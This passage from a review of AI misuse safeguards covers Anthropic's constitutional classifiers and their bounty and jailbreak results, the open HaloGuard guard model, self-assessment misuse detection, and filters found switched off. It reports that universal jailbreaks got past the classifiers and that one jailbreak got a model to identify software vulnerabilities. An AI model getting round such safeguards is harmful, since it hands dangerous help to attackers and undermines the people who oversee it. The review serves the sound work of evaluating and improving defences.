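In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier, and the verdict depends on a weighted average of their scores. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

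*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this with the 0.38% reported for the first generation, but most of the improvement did not come from the new design. The researchers' own version of the old design, built for comparison, refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new design's savings in compute are much clearer, since the final system's safeguards use about a thirtieth as much as that version's.

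Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions. The same had been true of the intermediate two-stage system, and the *Constitutional Classifiers++* abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, presents that result as protection against universal jailbreaks. But according to a footnote in the full paper, expert attackers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

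The Poisson interval for the bounty's 569,000 queries therefore does not apply to attackers with more skill or better software. The favourable result for the final system comes from the same kind of programme, so it might not hold against such attackers either. Anthropic has also described universal jailbreaks found by government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, and says it used them to improve its safeguards.

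### An open version built from contrasting pairs

Outsiders can't retrain Anthropic's classifiers or inspect their internals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model that follows the same approach and that anyone can download. The model comes in two sizes, 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. It reads only prompts, so it can't detect harm that depends on the reply.

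Its constitution has 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and much of the alarming vocabulary but change the purpose. They might pair a request for help committing arson with a question about how investigators recognise arson. These pairs are a form of contrast set, like the templates that OpenAI used to repair its moderation model. The developers also applied the same disguises, such as role-play, to harmful and harmless requests, so that a disguise would not itself indicate harm. They put both halves of each pair in the same set, either training or test, because a model trained on one half might otherwise recognise the topic of the other.

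On seven benchmarks, the smaller model had an average F1 score of 90.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other open guards, and it wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. The main results don't include a version trained without the pairs, so it's unclear from them how much the pairs contributed. HaloGuard had a large lead on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, which may be partly because its developers modelled the style of some training prompts on the training portions of those two datasets.

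The developers also argue that HaloGuard's miss rate on harmful prompts is 3.1% rather than the 9.5% measured on the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men. That example is convincing, but they judged the prompts by HaloGuard's own constitution. People who did not build the model would need to repeat the review before the corrected rate could count as an independent result.

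An early version of the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm because the developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both the harmful and harmless examples in each pair. The table shows how often the released models wrongly flag harmless prompts in a multilingual test.

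| Language group | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |

Performance on Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the languages in Arabic script is now about as good as on English, so non-Latin script no longer seems to trigger errors by itself. The developers attribute the remaining errors in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to thin training data. Someone could test this by adding harmless training examples in only one of these languages and checking whether performance on the others also improves.

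### Anthropic's safeguards in 2026

Not every failure since then has led to a redesign. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got one of them, Claude Fable 5, to identify software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded with an improved classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CAISI tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", but the 99% figure applies to only one known technique.

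Anthropic also published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, and a draft scale for jailbreak severity. Such definitions make tests easier to compare. The 2025 paper defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, while its sequel required only a majority, so the count of universal jailbreaks can change even if the classifier doesn't.

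A newer safeguard has the guarded model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies that asks for a safety assessment. Like a probe, the method reuses computation the model has already done, and it can take the whole conversation into account. At a 1% false alarm rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with that classifier, not the share of real misuse caught. A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for automatic blocking, but it is more manageable when the assessments also rank conversations for human review. Zhang and colleagues say the method has already revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

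Even a good classifier works only when it is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Adversarial search against the classifiers themselves could not have found this failure, because finding it required testing the complete system as contractors were using it.
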